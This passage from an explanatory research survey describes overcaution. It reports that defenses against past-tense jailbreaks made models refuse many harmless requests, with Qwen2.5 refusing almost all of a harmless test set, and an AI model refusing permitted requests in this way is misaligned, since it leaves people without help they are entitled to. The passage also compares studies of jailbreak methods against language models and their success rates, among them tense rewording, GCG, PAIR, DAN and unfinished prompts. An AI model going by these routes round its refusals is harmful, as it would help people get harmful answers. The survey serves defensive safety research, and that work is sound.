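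They also did not ask the fine-tuned copies any harmless questions about the past. The 100 harmless requests they used would mostly not have revealed a copy that had learned to refuse because of the tense itself. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), a later study, gives some reason to worry about this. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak-style text. Afterwards the model refused 74% to 84% of harmless requests wrapped the same way, up from 20% to 22%. Refusals of plain harmless requests rose by fewer percentage points, from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%. That training set contained no harmless examples, so a mix with 95% ordinary conversation should have a milder effect. But OpenHermes is a general chat dataset, and nobody chose its conversations to show the model which past-tense questions about sensitive subjects it should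 answer.

Even a well-designed test of this kind would need someone to decide which questions are harmless. In its 2025 exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI listed Claude Opus 4's answer to a question about past tactics for promoting racism as a representative failure. Claude described segregation laws, voting restrictions and propaganda, much as a school textbook would, and noted why the history matters.

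The experiment has other gaps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one copy per mix, on one random split, so the table does not show how much the results would vary between training runs. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model in 2024. They did not check whether the copies had become worse at ordinary tasks.

### The same mixes on four open models

Park and colleagues filled some of these gaps while developing ASGuard, a defense against past-tense requests that they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. For comparison, they repeated the 5% and 30% mixes on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They again used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword the requests and allowed 20 attempts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They tested over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of about 1,000 harmless requests chosen to be difficult.

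| Model | Past-tense success: untuned | 5% refusals | 30% refusals | Over-refusal: untuned | 5% refusals | 30% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 42% | 21% | 3% | 28.9% | 50.8% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 47% | 0% | 12.9% | 38.8% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 38% | 0% | 0% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 28% | 21% | 8% | 43.5% | 57.9% | 91.8% |

As before, a larger share of refusals lowered past-tense success, or kept it at zero, and raised over-refusal in every model. But the 5% mix, which had cut past-tense success to zero on GPT-3.5 Turbo, did so only for Gemma-2. On Qwen2.5 it barely reduced past-tense success and tripled over-refusal. With 30% refusals, Qwen2.5 refused almost every request in the harmless test. These over-refusal rates are not comparable with the earlier 22% and 61%, because OR-Bench-Hard is a different and harder test.

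The number of refusals, and not just their share of the dataset, may explain part of the difference. Park and colleagues fixed the dataset at 1,000 examples for Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 and 5,000 for Gemma-2 and OLMo-2. At a 5% share, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 were trained on only about 50 refusals, compared with 394 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they stayed vulnerable. But Gemma-2 and OLMo-2 were each trained on about 250, and their attack success rates were 0% and 21%, so models evidently respond differently to the same recipe.

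The paper mentions 100 past-tense prompts in the training data, but 30% of 5,000 examples is 1,500 refusals, so prompts must have been repeated or appeared in several versions. The paper also does not describe a held-out half of the benchmark. If the models were trained on the same requests later used to test them, success rates on new requests would be higher than the table shows. These were also comparison runs for a rival method. Park and colleagues write that they used recommended settings for every method, but the settings for plain fine-tuning were the same for both mixes, and a developer who tuned them for each model might do better.

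The researchers measured general ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 kept their scores to within half a point, and OLMo-2 lost about two points at most. Gemma-2 fell from 72.2 to 43.1 with the 5% mix but only to 65.1 with the 30% mix. Refusals are unlikely to be the whole cause, since the dataset with fewer of them did more damage. An unstable training run seems more likely, and a repeat run would have shown whether that was the cause. The zero success rate for the Gemma-2 model trained on the 5% mix is also hard to interpret, because a model that has lost so much knowledge may be less able to give harmful answers.

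Training on the same kind of data with DPO had much less effect. Past-tense success fell from 42% to 38% on Llama-3.1, from 51% to 49% on Qwen2.5, from 38% to 37% on Gemma-2 and from 28% to 25% on OLMo-2. Over-refusal hardly rose, and on Gemma-2 it fell. Park and colleagues ran DPO for a single pass at half the learning rate of ordinary fine-tuning, so the model may have changed too little. Still, including past-tense refusals in the training data is not enough by itself.

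### Past-tense requests after the fix was public

Results published in 2024 showed that training on a few hundred past-tense refusals can nearly eliminate the attack on one model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did poorly in OpenAI's 2025 tests, which suggests that some commercial models still lacked this protection a year later.

A December 2025 audit found the gap in newer models. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) wrote 60 harmful prompts about West African settings, on subjects such as local fraud schemes and election interference. They put each one in four time frames, in English and Hausa, and sent them to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Across models and languages, 40.0% of answers to present-tense prompts were safe, compared with 15.6% for the past tense and 57.2% for the future tense. In English, GPT-5.1 gave safe answers to 61.7% of present-tense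 prompts and 16.7% of past-tense ones.

In this audit, 40% of answers to direct prompts were safe. Leading models usually refuse nearly all direct requests on standard benchmarks, so this rate suggests a strict judge, unusually mild requests, or both. Some of the prompts were about cheating in exams and tampering with electricity meters. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers, and human experts checked a sample of 270. The difference between tenses is more informative than the rates themselves, because the same judge scored every version of each prompt.

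Said and Sani did not retrain any models, and companies do not publish their refusal data. The audit therefore does not show whether developers never added past-tense refusals or added them and found that the protection did not extend to prompts like these.

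## Whether training on some rewordings protects against others

Developers cannot put every rewording into the training data, so adding past-tense requests to refusal training is much more useful if it also protects against rewordings the developers left out. The evidence conflicts. In a 2025 study, training cut the success rate of unseen attack styles by 10 to 30 percentage points, while in a 2026 study, training on a few variants of one trick gave almost no protection against the others. Part of the conflict arises because researchers define "unseen" differently.

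### What "unseen" can mean

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse past-tense versions of some harmful requests. Three tests could follow:

- **A new-request test** keeps the rewording and changes the requests. The developer takes harmful requests that were absent from training and puts them in the past tense with the same rewriter and the same instructions.
- **A new-variant test** changes how the rewording is done. People might write the past-tense questions by hand, or a different model might write them in a different style.
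- **A new-kind test** uses a rewording that the training data did not contain at all, such as the future tense, a translation or a role-play scene.

Only the new-kind test measures transfer in the strong sense. The fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo faced only a new-request test.

Whether an attack counts as a new kind or a new variant of a known kind depends on how broadly the researcher defines a kind. Calling an attack "unseen" means only that the researcher did not train the model on it. Most experiments start from a released chat model that has already had safety training on undisclosed data, which may include that attack.

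### From commands to past-tense questions

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) came closest to a test between tenses in *Mood Matters*. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, which has had no refusal training, on a tenth of a public chat dataset. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained three versions, one without harmful requests, one with refusals of harmful commands, and one with refusals of harmful requests in a mix of grammatical forms. In the last two, refusals made up 1% of the data.

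They then tested each version on the 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests in eight grammatical forms, with ten attempts per request. A request counted as a success if the judge model, WildGuard, classified at least one answer as harmful.

| Form of the test request | No refusals in training | Refusals of commands only | Refusals of mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Indirect statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
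| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |
| Abstract noun phrase | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

For the version trained only on commands, every row except the first tests a kind of wording that was not in its training. Refusal carried over unevenly to these other forms. Attack success fell by about four fifths for indirect statements, by a third for the past tense, and hardly at all for conditionals. The model still gave a harmful answer to more than half of the past-tense requests.

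The past-tense attack turns a command into a question and also moves it into the past, and the same column shows the effect of each change. Turning a command into a present-tense question raised the success rate from 0% to 38%. Moving the question into the past added another 20 points, while moving it into the future instead added only two. On this model, about two thirds of the past-tense gap therefore came from phrasing the request as a question. Training on refusals of present-tense questions might give some protection against past-tense ones, but Klerings and colleagues did not train a version on those alone.

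The version trained on mixed forms did much better, but it had seen all eight forms, and a single model had written both the training and test rewordings from the same instructions. It therefore passed a test of new requests in familiar forms. This confirms that direct training works even on a model with no earlier refusals.

The command row worsened from 0% to 23%. Klerings and colleagues think this happened because the mixed version was trained on fewer refusals of commands, while the rest of its training data was still mostly commands it should follow. If so, spreading a fixed number of refusals over more forms can weaken refusal of plain requests.

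The true success rates may be somewhat higher throughout. When the researchers labeled 120 answers by hand, WildGuard's labels differed from theirs on ten, and in nine of those WildGuard had labeled as a refusal an answer they considered compliant.

### Transfer between attack styles in Egida

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, found more transfer. Its dataset, Egida, contains 2,949 harmful requests from nine public collections and versions of them in 20 attack styles, for a total of 61,830 prompts. Most of the styles place the request inside a fixed template, but for two of them, the past tense and a request for a technical report, a language model rewrote each request.

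They divided the data by topic and by style at the same time:

| | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Violent crime, cybercrime, sexual content, hate, misinformation, dangerous acts and self-harm | Illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crime, health |
| Styles | 11, including the past tense | 9, including a well-known role-play prompt called DAN |

This design is strict because a test prompt differs from the training data in both subject and form. However, one of the nine test styles comes from ReNeLLM, a family of attacks that also supplied two of the training styles, so testing on that style is closer to testing on a new variant of a training style.

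Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained four chat models, two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They ran each model on the training prompts, kept the prompts that drew an unsafe answer, and paired each with a safe reply written by a different model. They then trained with DPO, using the model's own unsafe answer as the rejected reply. A past-tense prompt therefore entered a model's training data only if that model had answered it unsafely. The four datasets held between 2,153 and 6,410 examples.

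Attack success on the unseen styles and topics fell by 10 to 30 points. For most of the models, the first 2,000 examples brought most of the gain, though 2,000 examples were nearly all of the smallest dataset. Qwen 2.5 7B was the exception and improved steadily as the data grew. Llama Guard 3 judged whether attacks succeeded. On 1,000 requests that people also labeled, its labels matched theirs 78% of the time, slightly more often than the people's labels matched each other.

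They also varied the number of styles in the training data from one to 12 (presumably counting the plain request) and the number of topics from one to six. More variety lowered attack success in some cases, but not significantly, and the amount of data mattered more. Attack success differed much more between styles than between topics, which suggests that models generalize more easily to a new topic than to a new style.

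This result offers only limited support for tense augmentation, where a developer who has only one rewording might hope to make up for it with more examples. Past-tense prompts were in the training data, so the study cannot show whether training on other styles protects against the past tense. None of the nine test styles changed the grammar of the request. They wrap it in a longer text, as several of the training styles do, so the results mostly show transfer from some templates to others. The four models had also had extensive safety training before the experiment, so the new examples may have strengthened refusals that the developers had already taught, including refusals of DAN, which had been public for a long time. Llama 3.1 70B, the safest of the four afterwards, also began to refuse more harmless prompts.

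### Unfinished prompts

In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) studied a much smaller change. They found that chat models often answer a harmful request if the prompt breaks off mid-sentence, because the models tend to finish the sentence before refusing. The request keeps its wording and only the prompt's ending changes. The researchers sorted these endings into nine categories by the role of the last phrase in the sentence.

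As a remedy, the researchers wrote 1,000 unfinished harmful prompts, paired each with an immediate refusal, and fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B on them using LoRA. The prompts used three endings: a bare comma and one phrase from each of two categories. The other seven categories appeared only in the test.

The training barely generalized. One trained ending clearly improved, and the other trained endings hardly changed. Of the seven untrained categories, one improved and the rest stayed about the same or got slightly worse. Complete requests, which were not in the training data, improved more than unfinished ones.

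If unfinished prompts are one kind of attack, this test covered only new variants of it. The test prompts differed from the training prompts by a few words at the end, a much smaller change than going from a template to a role-play scene. Failing on prompts this similar is a worse sign than failing on an unrelated attack.

The measurements are rough. Kim and colleagues counted any answer with a harmfulness score above zero as a success. On one set of unfinished prompts, their judge flagged 63% of the answers, while people flagged 47%. Prompt layout also made a large difference. Unfinished prompts succeeded against Llama 58% of the time as bare text, but only 18% of the time in the model's normal chat format. The training examples used a third layout, which may have kept some of the refusals from carrying over. This can't be the main reason, since the improvement on complete requests shows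 that the training generalized beyond its examples.

The same recipe made Qwen3 4B less safe. When the model refused, it did so sooner, but it produced harmful answers more often and its writing got worse. Kim and colleagues point out that Qwen usually answers a safe interpretation of a harmful request, and they think the training in blunt refusals conflicted with this behavior.

### Training against one attack and testing another

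R2D2 is the clearest case of protection against one attack failing to carry over to another. Its developers trained it against GCG, an automated search that adds a string of characters to the end of a request and keeps changing the string until the model complies. Past-tense requests still succeeded 98% of the time, the highest rate among the models tested in 2024. Even with the stricter Llama-3 70B judge, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured success rates of 56% for the past tense and 65% for the future tense.

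These numbers do not isolate the effect of the GCG training, because R2D2 was weak even against direct requests and Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test the same model without it. The training may have helped a little against changes of tense, but not nearly enough to protect the model.

Another defense, deep alignment, trains the model on harmful requests followed by the start of a harmful answer and then a refusal, so that it learns to stop partway. Klerings and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2 9B trained this way and found that the gap between commands and the most successful grammatical form had shrunk only from 25 points to 19.

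Park and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, from the past tense to other attacks. Their defense, ASGuard, targets attention heads, the components of a language model that pass information between tokens. It finds the heads involved in successful past-tense jailbreaks and rescales their output. The researchers then fine-tune the model on past-tense refusals with the rescaling in place, and remove the rescaling afterwards.

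They tried the resulting Llama-3.1 8B on GCG and on LogiBreak, an attack that rewrites requests as formal logic:

| Attack on Llama-3.1 8B | Untreated model | ASGuard trained on the past tense | ASGuard trained on the attack itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 15% | 1% | 1% |
| LogiBreak | 30% | 15% | 13% |

Past-tense training protected the model against the two attacks almost as well as training on them directly. This is the strongest evidence that past-tense training can help against other attacks. However, the model trained on the past tense also refused 67% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, up from 29%, so some of the apparent transfer probably comes from the model refusing anything suspicious more readily. Park and colleagues did not run the two attacks on models given only ordinary fine-tuning on past-tense refusals, so the result may not extend to those models.

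Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.1 8B on refusals of GCG or LogiBreak prompts, with refusals making up 30% of the data, reduced the success of the attack it trained on to 2% for GCG and 0% for LogiBreak. But it also made the model less safe on ordinary requests. The model's refusal rate on a set of openly toxic prompts fell from 88.5% to 66.1% after training on GCG prompts and to 59.3% after training on LogiBreak prompts. Training on past-tense refusals raised the rate to 91.9%. GCG and LogiBreak prompts look odd, whereas past-tense questions look like ordinary English, so the model may have learned from the two attacks to refuse prompts because they look odd.

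### AttentionSwitch

The most encouraging result comes from a method that leaves the model's weights as they are. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, adjust how strongly a fifth of a model's attention heads contribute to its computation. For each chosen head, and at each token of the prompt, the method multiplies the head's output by a factor

α = exp( ln 5 · tanh( q·w/√d + b ) )

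- q is the head's query vector, which the head uses to decide which other tokens to draw information from. The method rescales it to a standard size first.
- w and b are the numbers that training adjusts, and d is the length of q.
- tanh maps any number to one between −1 and 1, so α always lies between 0.2 and 5.

A factor below 1 weakens the head and a factor above 1 strengthens it. Because α depends on q, the method can strengthen a head for one prompt and weaken it for another. Training chooses the heads and the factors together. The method adds only tens of thousands of parameters to a model with billions, and it acts only while the model reads the prompt.

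Obidov and colleagues trained it on 15 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 15 harmless prompts paired with the model's normal answers. They then tested it on 2,115 new harmful prompts, spread equally over nine families of attack. The standard version trained on three of the families: plain harmful requests, jailbreaks that people had written, and GCG. They also trained versions on each of these alone. Averaged over five models, the results were:

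| Harmful training examples | Harmful prompts rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Harmless but suspicious-looking prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| GCG only | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

Training on plain requests alone did as well as training on all three families, even though it left eight of the nine test families unseen. Over-refusal rose by less than two points. After full fine-tuning on the same number of examples from the three families, the models rejected 96.1% of the harmful prompts but answered only 24.6% of ordinary requests.

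The average slightly overstates the protection against rewording, because six of the nine families attach an optimized string to the request and leave its wording alone. The two most relevant families are the human-written jailbreaks and PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. After training on plain requests only, the models rejected 94% of the human-written jailbreaks, up from 57%, and 94% of the PAIR prompts, up from 49%. When the researchers let PAIR rewrite its prompts against the defended models, rejection fell to 82%. This is still a large improvement on the undefended models, but about three times as many prompts got through as when PAIR could not adapt.

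None of the nine families changes the tense of a request. The result shows that refusal of plain requests can extend to very different attacks, but it is still a guess that a model with this defense would also refuse past-tense questions.

### What could reconcile the results

The studies differ in how many attempts they allow per request. AttentionSwitch's rejection rate of 96.4% comes from one answer per prompt, so 3.6% of prompts succeeded. If each request had that same chance on every independent attempt, about 31% would succeed within ten attempts. By the same calculation, the 58% that Klerings and colleagues measured over ten past-tense attempts corresponds to about 8% per attempt. This conversion is rough, since some requests succeed much more easily than others, but 8% is much closer to 3.6% than 58% is.

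When Obidov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on their 30 examples using LoRA, it rejected 79% of the harmful prompts, down from 87% before any defense. Its rejection of human-written jailbreaks rose from 72% to 98%, but its rejection of plain harmful requests fell from 94% to 78%, even though the training data contained equal numbers of both. AttentionSwitch, with the same model and data, rejected 99.6% overall. The experiment on unfinished prompts used LoRA on the same chat model, with the same learning rate and rank (the setting that governs how many weights LoRA adds), so its poor transfer may be partly due to LoRA. A method that can only turn existing components up or down may also have less capacity to memorize particular phrases.

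DPO worked well on Egida but had almost no effect when Park and colleagues applied it to past-tense refusals. One likely reason is that they used only about 100 distinct harmful prompts, while Egida has thousands.

More training examples helped in Egida, but a shortage of data probably does not explain the failure on unfinished prompts. Kim and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples, and after 1,000 examples of Egida's DPO data, Llama 3.1 8B was already safer than Qwen 2.5 72B. AttentionSwitch needed only 15 harmful prompts, but example counts are hard to compare across methods, and 15 would probably not be enough for ordinary fine-tuning.

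AttentionSwitch and Egida both began with chat models that already refused most plain harmful requests, so training only had to extend that refusal to new wordings. Klerings and colleagues had to train refusal from scratch. This may be why training on commands transferred so weakly in their experiment, although commercial chat models with far more safety training also refused past-tense requests less reliably.

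Model family seems to matter too. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that it had more influence than size on how much DPO improved a model, and they could not explain this from differences in the published training details. Qwen models were harder to improve in three studies. They gained more slowly on Egida, Qwen3 got worse after training on unfinished prompts, and the 5% past-tense mix hardly helped Qwen2.5. None of the five models used to test AttentionSwitch was a Qwen.

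Refusals of commands carried over well to indirect statements but very poorly to conditionals. R2D2's training protected it from added strings but did little against changes of tense, which leave no strange text in the prompt. Both results fit the idea that protection fades with distance, as Addepalli and colleagues found for paraphrases. But the number of changed words is a poor measure of that distance. Training on some unfinished prompts did not protect against others with different endings, even though the prompts were almost identical as text.

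Researchers could measure how far protection extends by leaving out one form at a time. With the eight forms in *Mood Matters*, they would train eight times, each time on seven forms, and test on the missing one. The run without past-tense questions would show whether training on a varied set of other forms protects against the past tense, and the run without future-tense questions would show whether past-tense training carries over to the future tense. Klerings and colleagues needed about five hours per run on two GPUs, so all eight would take about 40 hours.

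## Why the learned refusal stays tied to wording

When a model starts refusing past-tense requests after training on past-tense refusals, it could have learned either of two rules. Under a content rule, it refuses because the request is harmful, and tense no longer matters. Under a tense rule, it refuses because the question is about the past and touches a risky topic. Both rules would get a perfect score on harmful past-tense requests, the only rewording that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried on their fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Other tests would tell them apart:

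| Test | Content rule predicts | Tense rule predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in the future tense | More refusals than before the patch | About as many as before |
| Harmless past-tense questions on sensitive topics | Answers | Refusals |
| Measurements inside the model | A signal for harm drives refusal in every tense | A signal for the past tense also feeds into refusal |

Neither rule explains why the fine-tuned copies refused more harmless requests in the present tense. The model probably also learned to refuse sensitive topics more readily in any tense. This would make future-tense attacks succeed less often too, so a drop in their success rate would not be enough to show that the model had learned the content rule. A good test needs harmful and harmless requests on the same topics in every tense.

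### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) studied a similar problem in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They took language models that did well on a standard benchmark but badly on a modified version of it, fine-tuned them on a small number of the modified examples, and tested them again on both versions. If a model then did well on both, its original training data had a gap and the model had the ability all along. If nothing changed, the problem was probably in the model itself. The third possible outcome was a lower score on the original benchmark.

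Most of the tests used natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. One modified benchmark added the meaningless phrase "and true is true" to a sentence. Training on a hundred of these examples, less than 0.03% of the original training data, closed over 90% of the performance gap for one model. Training on misspelled sentences barely helped.

A benchmark of numerical reasoning produced the third outcome. One model closed the whole gap after 100 examples, which is too few to learn arithmetic, and got worse on the original benchmark. About a third of the new examples contained "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the same correct label, so a few simple rules were enough to score over 80%.

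By this logic, the GPT-3.5 Turbo result looks like a gap in the data. A few hundred examples fixed the failure, so the model must have been able to refuse past-tense requests. But the rise in over-refusal resembles the third outcome. Liu, Schwartz and Smith also warned that their method reveals little when nearly all the new examples have the same label, because the model can learn to always give that label. All 394 past-tense examples had the same refusal as their answer.

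Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) objected in *Diversify Your Datasets* that a successful inoculation may only show that the model has learned the particular dataset. When they varied the sentences between training and testing, their model had trouble generalizing to sentences of different complexity and failed when the test used a different range of numbers. The past-tense experiment is open to the same objection, since one model probably wrote both the training and test questions.

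### Removing a shortcut or adding an exception

A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not the reason the answer is right. In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) used an artificial task, in which they controlled every feature, to test whether extra training examples make a model drop a shortcut.

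A small network had to label lists of ten numbers. In one version of the task, the correct label was 1 if the list contained the same number twice in a row. In the original training data, all of these lists contained a 2 and no other list did, so the network could succeed by looking for a 2. The researchers then added lists that had the same number twice in a row but no 2.

With up to about 2,000 such lists, or 1% of the training data, the network got better at the new lists but no better, and sometimes worse, at lists with neither feature. It seemed to have replaced one shortcut with another, labeling lists without a 2 as positive whether or not they had a repeat. Accuracy rose on every kind of list only with more examples, which suggests the network had begun to use the repeated number itself.

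If refusal training works similarly, harmful content corresponds to the repeated number, and the usual phrasing of a request corresponds to the 2. Adding a small number of past-tense refusals might then teach the model to refuse any request that departs from the usual phrasing, including harmless history questions. Developers who tested only harmful past-tense requests would see an improvement and miss the new shortcut.

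The 1% threshold comes from a network trained from scratch on lists of numbers, so it should not be applied to a chatbot. How hard the right feature is to detect is probably more relevant. When Jha and colleagues made it easy to detect, the network learned to rely on it even with one counterexample for every 10,000 ordinary positive examples. When it was hard to detect, the network could stop using the shortcut without reliably using the right feature. Whether augmentation teaches the content rule therefore depends partly on how easily a model can detect harm in a past-tense question.

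### Safe answers that the model rarely gives

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, looked for that ability in models with ordinary refusal training. They trained the base version of Llama-3.1 8B on either a small dataset of 800 harmful and 2,500 ordinary requests or a large one of 5,000 harmful and 30,000 ordinary requests.

The researchers tested the models on direct harmful requests and four kinds of attack that were not in the training data: popular jailbreak templates, a role-play that pretends to use a cipher, past-tense questions and persuasive scenarios. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. The first two columns below show attack success when the model gave its single most likely answer. For the other two columns, the researchers sampled several answers to each prompt and counted the attack as successful only if every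 answer was harmful.

| Test | Small dataset, one answer | Large dataset, one answer | Large dataset, safest of 8 | Large dataset, safest of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 7.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Jailbreak templates | 31.5% | 45.5% | 20.5% | 5.0% |
| Cipher role-play | 50.0% | 58.0% | 34.0% | 16.5% |
| Past tense | 66.0% | 50.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Persuasive scenarios | 84.0% | 92.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% |

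Taking the safest of 128 answers cut attack success by 60% on average. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models had learned enough about safety in pretraining, but that refusal training failed to bring out that knowledge consistently.

More training data helped against past-tense requests, even though the researchers had not added any on purpose. The improvement was larger for a 70-billion-parameter model, where the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 40%. But more data did not help the 8B model against the other three attacks. Refusals made up 24% of the small dataset and 14% of the large one, so the comparison changes their share as well as their number. The persuasive test had only 50 prompts, so its rise from 84% to 92% could be chance.

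The safest-of-128 figure measures whether the model can produce a safe answer, but it is a poor guide to safety in use. If a model gives a harmful answer 95% of the time, the chance that all 128 answers are harmful is 0.95¹²⁸, or about 0.1%, so this very unsafe model would get a nearly perfect score. A user normally sees one answer, and an attacker can keep asking until a harmful one appears. To benefit from the safe answers, a developer would have to generate many replies to each prompt and have a reliable judge choose among them.

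On some prompts, even the latent ability to answer safely is doubtful. For 20 of the 100 past-tense prompts, all 64 sampled answers were harmful. If the model had a 5% chance of answering such a prompt safely, all 64 answers would be harmful only about 4% of the time, so its real chance was probably below 5% on most of these prompts. Vague or irrelevant answers may also have counted as safe, which would overstate the ability.

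### The error bound

To explain the failures, Wang and colleagues borrowed an inequality from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies models that meet different data in use than in training. In simplified form:

test error ≤ training error + d(training, test) + λ

Here, error means the rate at which harmful requests succeed. Augmentation affects each term differently:

- **Training error** is the failure rate on requests like those in the training data. For the 8B model trained on the large dataset, it was about 3.5%, the rate for direct requests. More examples usually lower it. Adding past-tense requests may raise it at first, because the model then has harder examples to learn.
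- **The distance d** measures how differently the model represents training requests and test requests internally. Past-tense refusals put past-tense questions into the training data, so the distance to past-tense test requests should shrink. The distance to a translated or encoded request may not change at all.
- **The constant λ** is the error that would remain even with the best rule the model could learn for both sets of requests. More data normally leaves it alone. But if developers pair real history questions with refusals by mistake, no single rule can fit those labels and also answer such questions correctly in use, so λ grows.

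The past-tense attack succeeded 50% of the time on this model. If the bound holds, d and λ must together account for at least 46.5 points. But the bound is only an upper limit on the failure rate, so a large distance does not guarantee a high one. A model could represent the two tenses very differently and still refuse harmful requests in both.

Wang and colleagues judged d by eye rather than calculating it, using plots that reduce the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading a prompt) to their main directions of variation. In the refusal-trained model, direct harmful requests lay well apart from ordinary requests. The four unseen attacks overlapped with the ordinary requests and lay away from the direct harmful ones. Plots from four layers showed the same pattern.

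The researchers also plotted two models trained with methods that act on internal representations. In both, all the attacks were separate from ordinary requests and closer to direct harmful ones. The past-tense attack succeeded on 2% of prompts against each, compared with 21% against the chat model they were built from. This fits the theory, but part of the difference between the plots may be because that chat model already had safety training, while the refusal-trained model started from a base model. Wang and colleagues' remedy, training the model to reason about safety before it answers, also brought the attacks closer to direct harmful requests in the plots.

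### Whether tenses need separate representations

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested that refusal carries over between languages but not between tenses because of how models represent them. Models seem to map the same concept in different languages to similar internal representations, so refusals learned in English also work in other languages. They argued that different tenses necessarily require different representations. They did not test this explanation, but later research is relevant to both claims.

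That research builds on two findings summarized in *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in a model's activations that controls refusal. Removing it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found that a separate direction represents harmfulness, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

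A past-tense question could therefore weaken the harm signal, or leave it intact but break its link to refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, notes that refusal rates cannot distinguish these two failures, although they call for opposite remedies. A lost harm signal requires more or better safety data, while a broken link requires a repair to how the model uses the signal. The study also tried to tell the two failures apart from the model's activations, but this did not work well enough to report as a finding.

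Klerings and colleagues ran the most direct test across tenses. They built a simple classifier that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless commands, and applied it to held-out requests in all eight of their grammatical forms. Its accuracy stayed at about 70% in every form, while attack success varied widely, so at least part of the harm signal survives a change of tense. That accuracy is modest, since guessing would give 50%, but the test was difficult because the harmless requests were on the same subjects as the harmful ones.

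The researchers also found a feature in an early layer of Gemma-2 2B that responds to commands. Strengthening it made the model refuse every harmful request it had previously answered in another form, including all 17 in the past tense. Strengthening randomly chosen features did this for only 18% of requests. The command feature also made the model refuse about half to two thirds of the borderline harmless requests it had answered. With the feature weakened, the model no longer refused 23% of harmful commands, but it gave harmful answers to only 8%. Refusal in this model seems to depend on the combination of harmful content and command phrasing. Similar features in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B also triggered refusal almost every time.

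Refusal probably stays tied to wording because of the data that developers use after pretraining. In three open collections, between 59% and 87% of prompts ended in a command, depending on the collection and the stage of training, and the rest ended in a question. In two of the collections, the safety examples were more evenly balanced between commands and questions, but refusal in models trained on them still depended on wording. Balancing the refusals alone may not be enough if nearly all the ordinary instructions are commands.

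Klerings and colleagues also found that hypothetical requests in the conditional were the most successful form of attack against all 16 chat models they tested. This casts doubt on one explanation for why future-tense attacks work less well than past-tense ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion thought that refusal data might contain more harmful requests about the future or about hypothetical events. If so, models should have refused the conditional requests more often.

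Other evidence also suggests that models often recognize the harm and answer anyway. In successful past-tense attacks on OpenAI's o1 models, Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that the summary of the model's reasoning included a statement that the request might be harmful. The model then often answered because the question was about history.

Park and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the attention heads involved in past-tense jailbreaks. A simple classifier using the output of one such head could tell past from present tense with up to 77% accuracy. They think these heads mark the question as historical and so prevent refusal. But switching off all the heads they had identified lowered past-tense success by only 4 to 13 points, so the heads explain only part of the attack. Park and colleagues inferred from earlier research that the model still recognized the harm, and did not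 measure this directly.

After Llama-3.1 8B was trained with the defense, most of these heads no longer appeared in the analysis of successful jailbreaks. One head distinguished the tenses slightly better than before, with 73.44% accuracy instead of 71.88%. Those percentages fit a test of 64 prompts, where the difference would be a single prompt. The model evidently still represented tense, but its refusals depended on it less. This somewhat supports the content rule, although the model also refused far more harmless requests.

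The plots from Wang and colleagues seem to suggest the opposite, since past-tense attacks overlapped with ordinary requests. The two results may be compatible, because the plots show the directions in which activations vary most, which may reflect topic or style, while the classifier is specific to harm. The type of attack may matter too. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) reviews some studies in which successful jailbreaks weakened the harm signal, and others in which the signal remained while refusal weakened.

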